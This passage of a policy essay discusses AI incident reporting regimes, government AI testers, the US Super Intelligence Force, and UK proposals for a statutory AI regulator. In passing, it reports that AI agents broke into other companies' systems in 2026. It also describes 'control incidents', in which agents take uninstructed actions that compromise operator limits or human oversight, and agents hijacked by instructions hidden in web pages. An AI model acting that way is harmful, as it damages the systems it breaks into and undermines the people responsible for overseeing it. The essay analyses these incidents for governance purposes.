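Mandatory incident reporting does not guarantee that the public learns about incidents. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, several jurisdictions already had mandatory incident reporting when AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, but the public found out only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, the victims of the break-ins and government evaluators. California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but the European rules do not require an independent investigation.

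The threshold matters because companies can choose whether to disclose incidents they are not required to report. On 16 October three American agencies, including the US centre's parent institute, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Under their new definition, explained in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. The agencies also defined near misses as events that did not become incidents but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

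With a shared definition, a company can't easily describe a break-in as surprising behaviour and leave it out of its count. But the definition doesn't cover cases where an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, because the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed. A company that reported only control incidents could therefore leave out agents that are easy to hijack.

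The White House is also planning a reporting system meant to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and ways around safeguards. It is unclear whether the public will see any of the reports. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. If the reports stay private, they may still help an agency protect a hospital in time, but voters and customers would not learn from them which developers keep having accidents.

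The nuclear industry provides the best argument against publishing evaluations. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which may lead managers to speak more openly. But insurers and the nuclear regulator can act on those evaluations. Where testers can only advise, publication is one of the few ways to put pressure on a company.

Lawyers may tell a company to investigate less if each honest report could help someone sue it. AI regulators could copy aviation by reducing penalties for companies that report incidents promptly, without excusing recklessness. They could also publish the facts after the company has repaired the flaw. A company that waits months to report an incident should not get the reduced penalty.

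Employees are another source of information when official reports fail. Former staff told a Commons committee that contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage people from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Without legal protection for whistleblowers, a company can control much of what outsiders learn even if its formal reports are accurate.

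### A public body that can afford to disagree

Officials whose agency has its own funding and experts can criticise a developer without losing the means to do their work. They also need protection from political leaders. In the United States, the White House has done more visible damage to the independence of government testers than the companies have, by halting the testers' publications and removing a director after four days. UK AISI is in a stronger position, but it has no basis in statute, so a future government could close it or change its mandate without asking Parliament.

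Trump's main response to the incidents of 2026 was to set up the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, on 4 October. It has plenty of influence but little independence. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who also heads the FTC, and Emil Michael of the defence department, who is designing the reporting system. Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the Accord.

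The Force has 120 days, until February 2027, to recommend how the government should handle AI. It has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. Stan lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last comes closest to covering whether companies keep their promises.

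In some ways this is an improvement. Promises are harder to forget when an official's job includes asking about them, and the Force's members, unlike the US centre's testers, run agencies that can act on what they learn. Clayton said that when Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the government immediately told it to help those affected and prevent a repeat. The Force's leaders warned all developers that they would not tolerate delayed notification. Two months later, the Force's members agreed the first dates for the Accord with the six companies.

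The Force still answers to a president who wants it to keep the United States ahead in AI. Clayton said that the government should be "the cop on the beat", but also that it should not hold developers back. These aims will conflict when a dangerous model is also the best American competitor to a Chinese one. The Force's reported design includes no rule for which aim comes first. The president could also disband the Force or replace its leaders before anyone outside government had read its findings.

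Private evaluators may also give politicians an excuse to neglect public ones. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked in the Associated Press report what role government testing plays if the largest companies are supposed to set up their own evaluations or hire outsiders. Government testers could examine the private evaluators' work and repeat a sample of their tests, but even that would require a larger staff than the US centre has.

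The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposes that ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide what risks society should accept, that UK AISI supply the technical evidence, and that a separate regulator enforce the rules. This might preserve some of the trust between developers' engineers and UK AISI's staff, who would not punish anyone. But engineers would soon notice if the institute passed what they told it straight to the regulator, so the law would have to specify what it must pass on, such as evidence of a severe danger that the company refuses to fix.

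Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a proposed central regulator for AI in all sectors could lack specialist knowledge and treat healthcare and legal services alike. This objection is much weaker for a regulator that deals only with the few companies that build the most capable models, since testing such a model for hacking skill requires the same expertise whoever buys it.

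### A date for the law, or for the end of the promise

Most of the agreements are meant to last only until something more permanent replaces them, but few specify when that will be. An agreement could set a date on which it ends or legislators vote on a replacement. The European carmakers' target worked a little like this. Once it was clear that the carmakers would miss it, officials could no longer say that the promise needed more time, and a law followed in 2009.

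In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (February 2025), Wildeford argued for such a sequence. Companies first try out practices, those that work become standard in the industry, and legislators then make them compulsory if too few companies follow them. He wrote that airlines' voluntary safety practices later formed the foundation of federal aviation rules. But he doubted that there is enough time to do the same with AI, because aviation had decades to learn from its accidents and an AI disaster could be too large for anyone to learn from afterwards.

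American states have moved faster than Congress. Illinois requires safety audits, and California, where legislators took up auditing in the bills SB 813 and AB 1405, has created a process for validating AI auditors. Each measure covers a weakness in the other. Without validation, Alder from the earlier example might meet an audit requirement by hiring the consultants who designed its controls, and a developer that no law requires to be audited can ignore validated auditors altogether. Even under both measures, a company that can choose freely among validated auditors can look for the most lenient one.

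In Britain, three proposals for similar powers appeared within little more than four months. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a regulator that could compel companies to give access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when someone identifies a harm. The institute argued that UK AISI had built excellent technical skills, but that nothing connected its findings to regulatory action. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reported that in September the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a statutory oversight body that could impose sanctions.

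The most detailed of the three is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee named ten gaps and concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when UK AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

| Gap | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
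| No definition of unacceptable harms and risks | Ministers set the limits and answer to Parliament for them |
| No legal power to get access to models | Developers of high-risk systems give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| No independent check on safety claims | The regulator can require one |
| Weak controls on training, testing and internal use | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
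| No required safety evidence before release | Developers support their claims with evidence, and assess a system again after major changes |
| No mandatory incident reports | Developers must report incidents |
| No power to stop a model | The regulator can delay or ban a release, or suspend a service |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger safeguards, and international cooperation on high-risk releases |
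| Weak liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain, and ways for people to get redress |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session, which sets a rough deadline that only the government can meet. Members of Parliament can propose their own bills, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed one in 2026 to prohibit superintelligence. According to Mondaq, it was unlikely to get far without the government's support.

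The government normally takes two months to answer a committee, so its formal reply is due in January 2027. The closest it has come to answering was on 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before another committee of MPs. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he called for human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that benefits the public. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

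Burnham's aims address several of the ten gaps, but his method is different. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with evaluations. He gave a date only for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he wants the G20 group of large economies to sign in November 2027. The Commons committee had warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. A government that waits for the compact before it drafts a bill could still be relying on voluntary access in 2028.

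An expiry date could also do harm. If Congress is still deadlocked when an agreement ends, the public loses the companies' commitments and gets nothing to replace them. Companies that dislike the agreement would therefore have a good reason to prolong the deadlock. A safer clause would keep the commitments in place after the deadline but bar both the companies and the government from presenting the agreement as adequate. It could also require officials to report to the legislature on what each company had done. Where reserve powers exist, the deadline could bring them into force unless legislators voted otherwise.

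### When the law itself serves the industry

A statute does not end the contest over who benefits from the rules. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) described a race between developers of open and closed models, with each side seeking favourable regulation. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee saw a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture. It feared that a few companies could consolidate control of the market and stifle newcomers.

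Leading developers have asked for binding rules. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports that the legislation Amodei proposed in a November essay includes audits and independent evaluators. Developers' support doesn't make these ideas bad, but it gives legislators a reason to ask who would pay for them. Suppose compliance costs every developer $5 million a year. That would be 1 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.01 percent for one earning $50 billion. Legislators can reduce the larger company's advantage by exempting small developers, although a small company can also build a dangerous model.

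A law can also preserve a bad method. Wildeford cites the American law on environmental reviews, which has delayed clean energy projects, with full reviews sometimes taking more than four or five years. Developers update their models far more often than legislatures amend statutes. For example, less than a year after California's governor signed the state's law, officials found that its reporting threshold did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

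Britain faces a further limit because most frontier developers are abroad. In September 2026 the government rejected a proposed emergency power to shut down a dangerous model, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*, 2026). This is a good reason not to expect too much from a national law, but a weak objection to requiring tests before a company sells a model in Britain, because that rule would protect British users even if other countries did nothing.

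These objections are much stronger against laws that prescribe specific tests. A statute that requires a particular hacking test may be obsolete within a year, and the largest companies may have helped write it. Laws that give public testers the right to examine a model, require incidents to be reported or protect whistleblowers do not depend on one method of testing. Companies can still lobby to weaken these laws, but legislators would normally have to change the text in public, while a company can loosen its own practice without telling anyone.
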